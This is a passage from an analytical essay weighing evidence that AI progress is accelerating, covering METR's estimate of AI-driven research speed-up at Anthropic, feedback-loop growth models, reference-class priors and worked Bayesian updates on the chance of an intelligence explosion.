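The company data are much weaker evidence about acceleration, which can only be judged from a trend. Google's chart covers one period, so it shows no trend. OpenAI's data begin in January 2026, long after the supposed break. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, it will be the best reason to doubt the benchmarks. But four months is a short time, and researchers change what they ask agents to do. OpenAI reports that its staff now delegate more long and high-level tasks. A vaguely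 specified one-hour task is harder than a clearly specified one, so agents could improve a good deal while their success rate on one-hour tasks hardly changed.

### Discoveries in public records

If AI has become much more useful, people using it should be making discoveries faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for changes in slope in public records of discoveries, with January 2026 as the likely date for a break. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

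The sharpest change is in computer security, where the records count newly disclosed weaknesses in software. The last column extends the 2026 count to a full year:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | 2026 rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
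| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

These counts exaggerate the change in useful discoveries. The more serious categories have generally grown less, and so has the number of weaknesses that attackers use. One database recorded a 45% rise in disclosures in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, but only a 10% rise in weaknesses known to be exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so the second figure may catch up. AI's part in the rise is clear for OpenSSL, where METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39. But only 1.3% of Microsoft's disclosures credit AI.

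Mathematicians are writing more papers, but it is harder to tell whether they are discovering more. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Mathematicians resolved 13 entries on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026, two more and half of another had been resolved, with AI involved in one of the full solutions and in the partial one. This is faster, but the numbers are so small that it could be luck. Progress on the much longer list of problems that Paul Erdős left behind does seem to have sped up, first in 2024, for reasons nobody has explained, and again in 2026, when AI produced a large number of solutions.

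Cunningham and Rush find no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress, the kind that matters most for an intelligence explosion. They tracked seven records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the speed of commercial optimisation software and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. AI has contributed to two of them, making five of the improvements in the language model contest and cutting the record in an image recognition contest by about 23%. Neither contribution is outstanding by the standards of its contest. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up.

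This puzzles Cunningham and Rush, because AI systems have beaten the best known results on several individual optimisation problems. One possibility is that people have spent far more on using AI to search for security flaws. Another is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, in which case the public record would omit the discoveries that feed back into AI.

Neither the surge in security discoveries nor the lack of new algorithm records directly measures the rate of AI progress. Suppose the cost of finding a software flaw with AI halves every six months. Few flaws will be found this way while finding one costs more than it is worth to anyone. Once it costs less, companies will search all their old code at once, and discoveries will soar even though AI has improved at a steady rate. The same steady improvement could leave algorithm records unchanged for years if AI were still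 slightly worse than the experts who set them.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

The trend may have been faster since 2024 because developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, and if so, the faster pace can last only a limited time. In reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers had used little computing power on this for language models, so they could expand it very quickly. If it takes up 1% of a company's training budget, the company can increase it tenfold with little effect on its total spending. A second tenfold increase makes it as large as the entire original budget, and from then on it can grow only as fast as total spending on computing.

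*METR Time Horizons* uses this argument to predict that doubling times will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The gains from the faster period would remain: two years of doubling every three and a half months would make the time horizon about ten times as long as the old trend would have, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Progress would have accelerated without any feedback from AI to AI research, which would fit a steady-progress model quite well.

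The timing supports this explanation, and so does the kind of work that sped up. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI found the acceleration in programming and mathematics. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly argues that Mythos's methods probably work best where formal verification is possible. He adds that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. But algorithm records are also easy to check, and they haven't accelerated, so ease of checking can't fully explain the pattern.

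The one-time explanation faces a harder problem, because the boost should have started to run out. Epoch AI estimates that o3, from April 2025, used about a tenth as much computing for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. For Grok 4, released that July, xAI's presentation implied equal amounts, though Epoch AI estimates that the true ratio was between a tenth and one. At least one developer may therefore have used up most of the cheap expansion of reinforcement learning by the middle of 2025. Yet the ECI record rose as fast in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the eleven months before it.

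Other companies may have had further to go, and reinforcement learning wasn't the only new input. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use much more computing power while a model works out its answer, and that these changes came too close together to separate their effects. The faster rate could last well beyond any single boost, for as long as companies kept finding new inputs as old ones ran out and could pay to expand them.

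## How much of the acceleration AI itself has caused

The one clear acceleration in public models dates from 2024, when AI could do little AI research. To find AI's own effect, we have to look at more recent progress, much of it in unreleased models. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data.

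### What METR measured

METR's staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code statistics and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. They didn't test the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), didn't ask to.

The main measurement of the acceleration uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

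The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Before METR added the newest scores, the estimate was about 1.7, the figure in the system card (the technical report accompanying a model) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible.

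The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, and got estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. If METR assumes that the hardest tasks are much harder than the medium ones, the recent models that solve them score higher on the index, and progress seems to speed up more.

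METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some of the team disagreed. Those who reached this conclusion wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

### Where the 80% comes from

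Even a steady pace of progress normally takes more and more research effort, because ideas get harder to find. METR therefore considered a large acceleration surprising unless some input had grown unusually fast. METR is confident that growth in training compute, the obvious candidate, didn't speed up.

If Anthropic's overall progress sped up 1.9 times while training compute kept contributing at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose half of the earlier gains came from more training compute and half from better software (an invented split). Training compute still contributes 0.5 of the old pace, so software now has to contribute 1.4 instead of 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase.

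People METR interviewed gave different explanations for the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew to most of the acceleration by October 2026.

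METR's estimate for that month is roughly 80%. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the number. Applying it to the benchmark result takes three steps:

1. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9.
2. AI's 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.
3. Everything else contributed 0.18. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

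So AI's added help made progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period, or 1.6 times as fast as it would have been in the same year without that help. The calculation mixes two periods, since 1.9 is an average over the year and 80% applies only to the end of it. Using METR's October estimate of a doubled pace gives 1.8 instead of 1.7. Replacing 1.9 with the range of 1.3 to 3 gives anything from about 1.2 to 2.6, even if the 80% is exactly right.

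### What METR couldn't show

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

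METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. This doesn't support much confidence in thezvi's assumption that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence.

METR has some independence from AI companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also kept control of its conclusions. Outsiders cannot check how it weighed the evidence, which is a bigger problem than its ties to the companies.

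The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can check easily, so it may exaggerate progress in research as a whole. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post by Forecasting AI Futures, converted the jump in index score from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into time horizons and got 87 hours. The top of METR's own interval for an early Mythos Preview was 55 hours. The gap suggests that gains on the index can overstate gains elsewhere, but the evidence is weak because METR's measurement was so uncertain.

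METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The company's likely path over the next year is even less certain. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, so it isn't confident that it has found them all.

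### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had voted with emoji reactions and put little effort into their answers. An individual's productivity also differs from a company's pace, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

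People are also poor at estimating how long their work would take without AI, and measuring the speed-up directly has become difficult. METR tried this by having software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. Many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, which probably excludes those who benefit most and biases the result downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. It thinks AI speeds developers up more in 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

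Working faster doesn't necessarily increase the value of the work by the same factor. In METR's earlier survey, the estimated gain in the value of people's work was 1.4 to 2 times, whereas the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. If AI cuts the time to make a chart from an hour to two minutes, a researcher may make thirty charts and look at only two.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a demanding standard for even a fourfold productivity gain. The AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having no AI but every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to have been that useful. Someone who answers "12" in a productivity poll is probably thinking of the tasks AI does best.

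The code statistics have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) infers that each researcher's output has more than doubled, but this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code doubles the output. But if half of the new code is padding, output rises only about 1.6 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

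Even a trustworthy productivity figure would not show how much AI has sped up progress, because the effect also depends on labour's weight in research effort. If that weight is one-third, as in the earlier estimate of the loop's strength, making labour 12 times as productive raises research effort 2.3-fold. With a weight of 0.55, effort rises 3.9-fold. METR finds the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they are also consistent with much smaller and larger effects, so they should barely change anyone's estimate.

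### More computing, or catching up

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) makes a specific version of this argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their additional ideas.

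Tadepalli illustrates this with an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples research labour while research compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If compute triples as well, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the speed-up in logarithmic terms. If METR's 80% includes the effects of both labour and compute, labour's part is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half once the extra compute is counted, and says this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

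The argument is sound within its limits, but it starts from what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Research inputs were already growing fast at the old pace of progress, so only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration. AI companies don't publish their research compute, so outsiders can't tell how much extra growth there was.

METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because "caused by AI" is ambiguous. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made them worth running, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. The distinction matters for forecasting because a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so evidence for one should exclude gains that needed extra chips. Evidence for a wider loop, in which better AI earns the money for more computing, can include them. Tadepalli also concludes that his result favours regulations that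 restrict research compute.

Another rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. METR itself lists reasons why the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

Catching up with competitors can produce the whole effect. Suppose the industry's best models gain a steady 15 ECI points a year. A company starts level with them in March 2024 but gains only 11 points a year, so by October 2025 it is about six points behind. If it catches up within the next year, it gains about 21 points in that year, roughly 1.9 times its earlier rate. The industry hasn't accelerated, and AI needn't have contributed to the company's speedup. The company's figures are invented, but Anthropic's earlier models did trail the leaders on the ECI.

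But any boost from catching up should end once the company has caught up. Claude Fable 5 already held the public record in June 2026, and Models 2 to 4 came later. If their scores kept rising at the faster rate, as METR's estimate suggests, catching up can't be the full explanation. A slow baseline could still account for part of the 1.9, however long the faster rate lasted. In the example, growth at the industry's ordinary 15 points a year would be 1.4 times the company's old rate.

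The best test would be to repeat the measurement at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If several companies have doubled their pace, a slow start at Anthropic can't be the reason.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing lower numbers. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 Risk Report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

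METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's May 2026 review of the previous risk report objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing, and that the company overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

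The estimates kept rising in the autumn. According to thezvi, they were at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, before METR's 1.9. Newer models changed the estimate of the whole year's growth, and "at least 1.5" is only a lower limit, so these figures don't show that the pace itself rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks.

These numbers also measure slightly different things. The Risk Report's factor of two compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's 1.9 compares the past year with an earlier period, when AI already helped a little. If AI made research 10% faster in that earlier period, the speed-up of 1.6 from the added help would be almost 1.8 relative to having no AI. Anthropic's private estimate of just below two is therefore closer to METR's result than it looks.

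Anthropic's automation index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put it at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest stayed at its old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. A 1.6-fold speed-up would therefore also require AI to help with work that people still lead. When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

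### What AI can do without researchers

METR's interviewees also said that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people and doesn't yet contribute much on its own, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

The NanoGPT experiment described earlier is a more direct test because the agents had no human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports results for six models, which started from a version of the training code that volunteers had already optimised heavily and could spend up to $10,000 on each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains distinguishable from random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The project's maintainer thought that around 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many weren't very original.

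Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

Two papers and one optimisation contest are a small sample, and Anthropic has since built better models than any of those tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, the experiments fit what Anthropic's staff told METR. In 2026 AI could do much of the work of research, but people still had to choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers.

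### A loop that exists and a loop that sustains itself

If METR is even roughly right, a feedback loop exists. Anthropic's models help its researchers produce better models sooner than they otherwise would. The intelligence explosion hypothesis needs more than this, because the loop has to keep accelerating even when nobody adds people or chips. The growth model from earlier shows how far apart these two claims are:

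1. At a steady pace, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort.
2. Research effort grows because companies add people and chips, at a rate g, and because better software makes AI more useful, at k times the growth rate of software.
3. So software growth = r × g + r × k × software growth.
4. The strength of the loop is r × k. Rearranging gives software growth = r × g / (1 − strength).

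Without the loop, software would grow at r × g. The loop therefore makes progress 1 / (1 − strength) times as fast. A loop with a strength of one-half permanently doubles the pace without causing runaway growth. As the strength approaches 1, the speed-up grows without limit, and above 1 there is no steady pace.

Running the formula backwards turns an observed speed-up into a strength:

| Software pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up from AI | Strength of the loop |
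|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 1.9 times | 44% | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 2.8 times | 80% | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| 5 times | 80% | 2.8 | 0.64 |

The 2.8 comes from the earlier example in which training compute provided half of the progress. The 5 comes from combining the same assumption with METR's upper figure of three times. Most of these strengths are above the range behind Naam's estimate (0.09 to 0.19) and below the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

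The table can't show that the loop is too weak for an explosion, because the formula assumes that the pace has settled, which always gives a strength below 1. A runaway loop would also have passed through a 1.6-fold speed-up before reaching larger ones. If Anthropic's pace is still rising, the true strength is higher than the values in the table.

METR's main estimate can't show whether the pace is still rising, because it compares one average rate before October 2025 with one after. If the pace instead rose evenly from the earlier rate over the following year, an average of 1.9 times that rate would mean it had reached 2.8 times by the end. METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently increased, which would fit a rising pace, but the public can't see how strong those signs are.

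The speed-up could also be a one-time gain from AI. If writing code and similar chores took up a little under 40% of research time and AI made them instant, research would be about 1.6 times as fast. Better coding models would then add almost nothing, and further acceleration would require AI to take over other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The index doesn't distinguish this case from one in which each new generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last. Anthropic also kept hiring and adding training compute throughout the year, so the loop never depended on better software alone.

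## Setting a prior and updating on the evidence

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intelligence explosion given that estimate depends partly on how probable an explosion seemed beforehand and on how likely a doubled pace would be if no explosion were coming. Forecasters have to judge both numbers, but their choices then limit what they can reasonably conclude.

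### Choosing a reference class

A common way to set a prior is to collect similar past cases, called a reference class, and count how often the event happened among them. For an intelligence explosion, the prior depends almost entirely on which class is chosen.

Hanson counts two changes of growth rate in 2 million years. If every century is equally likely to contain a change, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.01%. If every doubling of output is equally likely to contain one instead, the chance is two in 26, or one in 13, per doubling. At recent rates, output doubles about five times in a century, so the chance of at least one change in that time is about 33%.

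Past technologies are another possible class. None of the five major inventions mentioned earlier, from electricity to the internet, produced a lasting rise in the growth rate. Taken literally, that record gives a prior of zero, which no evidence could ever raise. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

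chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no successes in five cases, the rule gives 1 in 7, or 14%. But if the forecaster adds farming and the steam engine as successes, the rule gives 3 in 9, or 33%.

A third reference class is beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. A commenter called taw argued on LessWrong that belief in a coming singularity belongs in this class, and that the class has a success rate of 0%. If a hundred such beliefs have all failed (the number is invented), Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of being right.

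| Reference class | Record | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of growth mode, counted in years | 2 in 2 million years | 0.01% per century |
| Changes of growth mode, counted in doublings | 2 in about 26 doublings | 33% per century |
| Major technologies since about 1900 | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| The same, plus farming and steam | 2 of 7 | 33% |
| Beliefs in a coming new world | 0 of 100 | 1% |

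These numbers describe different events. A new growth mode could arrive without any machine improving itself, and an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might take years to affect the world economy. The table is still useful as a warning against quoting any one row as what history shows.

### The outside view and its critics

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, defended the use of reference classes. He borrowed Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's distinction between the inside view, which imagines how a particular case will unfold, and the outside view, which relies on statistics from similar cases. Hanson argued that people are biased towards the inside view because they forget how quickly errors accumulate when they reason about details. From past growth modes, he concluded that the world was perhaps already overdue for another transition, which would take a few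 years at most. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating this case as exceptional, like those people made for internet companies during the dotcom boom.

Experiments support the outside view for everyday planning. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Students who expected to complete an essay ten days early finished it one day early, which was when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

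Yudkowsky accepts these results but doubts that they apply to self-improving AI. The students' next essay was about as similar to their past essays as those were to each other, and the same habits produced all of them. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. But animal brains, farming and industry differ enormously from one another, and AI differs from all of them.

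Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". Taw's class implies that nothing will happen, and Hanson's implies faster growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, it would have two members, the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution. He would conclude from it that people who expect things to continue as before will look absurdly conservative. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards which class was right, but that doesn't help anyone choose one beforehand.

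For unprecedented events, where the underlying causes have changed, *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recommends reasoning about those causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments are lopsided. Yudkowsky's example is the steady doubling of chip density, which depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times as fast replaced them, he would expect progress to speed up, but he wouldn't predict by how much. He recommends other methods for more familiar problems. Engineers understand every part of a moon rocket well enough to calculate the outcome in advance, while past cases are the best guide to how long homework will take.

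In the comments on the 2010 post, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thinks the important question is how well a forecaster's concepts have worked in other cases. Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving" have much less of a track record than the concepts economists use to study growth. Hanson wasn't very confident in his own extrapolation either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, Hanson gave that a probability between a quarter and a half.

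A comment on Hanson's post shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Hanson argued that first movers gained less from each successive transition, so one AI in a basement was unlikely to take over the world. The commenter replied that farming and industrial methods were easy to copy, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. By Hanson's standard, this is one more excuse for treating the next case as exceptional. But it is also a real difference, because the earlier gains spread through copying, and a forecaster who ignores it loses relevant information.

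Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about whether these few transitions resemble the shopping experiments. But his own method has less support than he suggests. He admits he can't think of a historical case where loose causal reasoning contradicted a surface trend and proved right. His prediction that research should speed up is also equally consistent with a temporary acceleration and a runaway one, so it helps very little in deciding between them, which is where forecasters now disagree.

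### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) uses reference classes to build a prior for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than for an intelligence explosion. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

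If each year counts as a trial, there were 64 failures to build AGI from 1956 to 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance of success within the next 16 years. But the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of trial length. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI within the first ten years would have been 99%.

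Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a much lower probability that the first trial succeeds. If that probability is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n).

He uses several reference classes to choose N. Established scientific fields often achieve their central aims eventually. He lists 11 that did, with a median time of 75 years, and estimates a first-year chance of 1/300 after adjusting for having picked successes. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a chance below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, but he doubts they resemble AGI much. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

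With N at 300, the calculation goes as follows:

1. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, so the chance of failure is 363/364.
2. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 363/379.
3. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

This assumes that a year is the right unit, regardless of how much research is done in it. Davidson also tries counting research effort, treating each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as a trial. He sets the chance per trial so that the result would stay at 4% if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11% a year, equivalent to two and a half years of typical growth in each calendar year.

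Alternatively, a trial can be a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. Here he assumes that five doublings of computing are worth one doubling of research effort. The result then also depends on how much companies will spend. The middle columns below convert his assumptions roughly into years of typical research growth:

| What counts as a trial | Failures by 2020 | Further trials by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
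|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| More research effort | about 160 | about 40 | 8% |
| More computing, with a $100 million training run by 2036 | about 190 | about 37 | 7% |
| More computing, with a $100 billion training run by 2036 | about 190 | about 69 | 13% |

Switching from years to research effort multiplies both the past failures and the future trials by 2.5, but N stays at 300, so the probability nearly doubles. With computing, even more trials have already failed, but the coming trials outweigh them if spending keeps rising fast enough. Davidson's central estimate for computing is higher still, at 15%, because he also considers comparisons with the computation in human brains and in evolution. Some of these comparisons start the count much later than 1956, which removes most of the past failures.

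The growth-mode estimates of 0.01% and 33% differ for the same reason. One uses years as trials, and the other uses doublings of output. A sensible choice between them depends on what causes the event. If new ideas cause changes in growth, doublings are the better unit, because a century of modern research produces far more ideas than a century of hunting. But this is a causal argument, so the outside view still needs some of the reasoning it was supposed to replace.

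Davidson's numbers are probabilities that AGI will arrive, not that an intelligence explosion will happen. AGI could arrive and then improve slowly, so a forecaster has to multiply the chance that it arrives by the chance of an explosion if it does. For example, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 25% chance of an explosion if it arrives would give a 2% chance of an explosion by 2036. This leaves out explosions that begin before AGI, with AI that is excellent at AI research but still poor at other things.

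As of 2026, these priors are also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Davidson deliberately excluded any evidence about how close AI is to human abilities. Updating only on the fact that AGI hadn't arrived by 2025 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, because the calculation ignores AI's progress in the meantime.

### Averaging over models

Davidson combines versions of his model that define a trial differently. He gives each version a starting weight, adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted the failures so far, and takes a weighted average of their predictions. His central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, comes from such an average, which also assigns 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

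Suppose three versions start with equal weight and have first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these versions, the probabilities of 64 straight failures were about 12%, 61% and 94%. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%, so the most optimistic version loses most of its influence, although nobody has shown that it is wrong. The average forecast for AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% under equal weights to 5.4%.

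Forecasters can also average estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion. A forecaster might give one-third of the weight to a feedback model that implies a 25% chance, and two-thirds to a 2% estimate based on the historical record. The weighted average is about 10%. Using only the likelier estimate would give 2% and ignore the one-in-three chance that the feedback model is right.

Forecasters should average the models' predictions, not their inputs. Forethought's range for r, the returns to research, is 0.5 to 2 on fixed hardware. In a simplified case where r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the probability of an explosion is only 50%, because 0.5 is well below the threshold of 1. Someone who averaged the two values first would get 1.25, which is above the threshold, and might confidently predict an explosion.

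The weights have to account for similarities between the models. Many growth models use the same basic equation with different inputs, so ten of them shouldn't get ten times the weight of one historical comparison.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives runaway growth a prior of 10%, temporary acceleration 30%, and steady growth (including a slowdown) 60%. The forecaster then sees a credible report that a leading AI company has doubled its pace, and judges the probability of such a report to be 0.6 under runaway growth, 0.4 under temporary acceleration and 0.1 under steady growth. These numbers are illustrative.

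Runaway growth gets 0.6 instead of nearly 1 because the loop might not be strong enough to notice yet. Steady growth gets 0.1 instead of zero because a company could double its pace by catching up with competitors, or the measurement could be wrong.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the report | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 25% |
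| Temporary acceleration | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Steady growth | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 25% |

The products add up to 0.24, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. The probability of runaway growth has risen from 10% to 25%, a big change from one report. Nearly all of this increase comes from the fall in the probability of steady growth. The odds of runaway growth against steady growth rose sixfold, from 1:6 to 1:1, but the odds against temporary acceleration rose only from 1:3 to 1:2.

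A doubling in the pace of AI progress is strong evidence that something has changed, but only weak evidence that the change is self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion, because a temporary acceleration would also speed up progress at first. The two differ mainly in what happens later. A forecaster who considers only an explosion and steady progress will give the explosion most of the probability that belongs to temporary acceleration.

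The prior also matters a great deal. Someone who shares Thorstad's view that the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence might start with runaway growth at 1%, temporary acceleration at 33% and steady growth at 66%. Updating on the same report raises runaway growth to only about 3% and temporary acceleration to 65%. The two forecasters' probabilities for an explosion still differ by a factor of eight, but both forecasters now think some kind of acceleration is more likely than not.

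### Allowing for a bad measurement

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the measurement is uninformative. This could happen if the index mostly reflected the choice of test tasks, for example. In that case the company would report a doubled pace with a probability of 0.3, whichever hypothesis was true. For runaway growth, the probability of the report becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.48. The others follow in the same way:

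| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the report | Prior × probability | Posterior |
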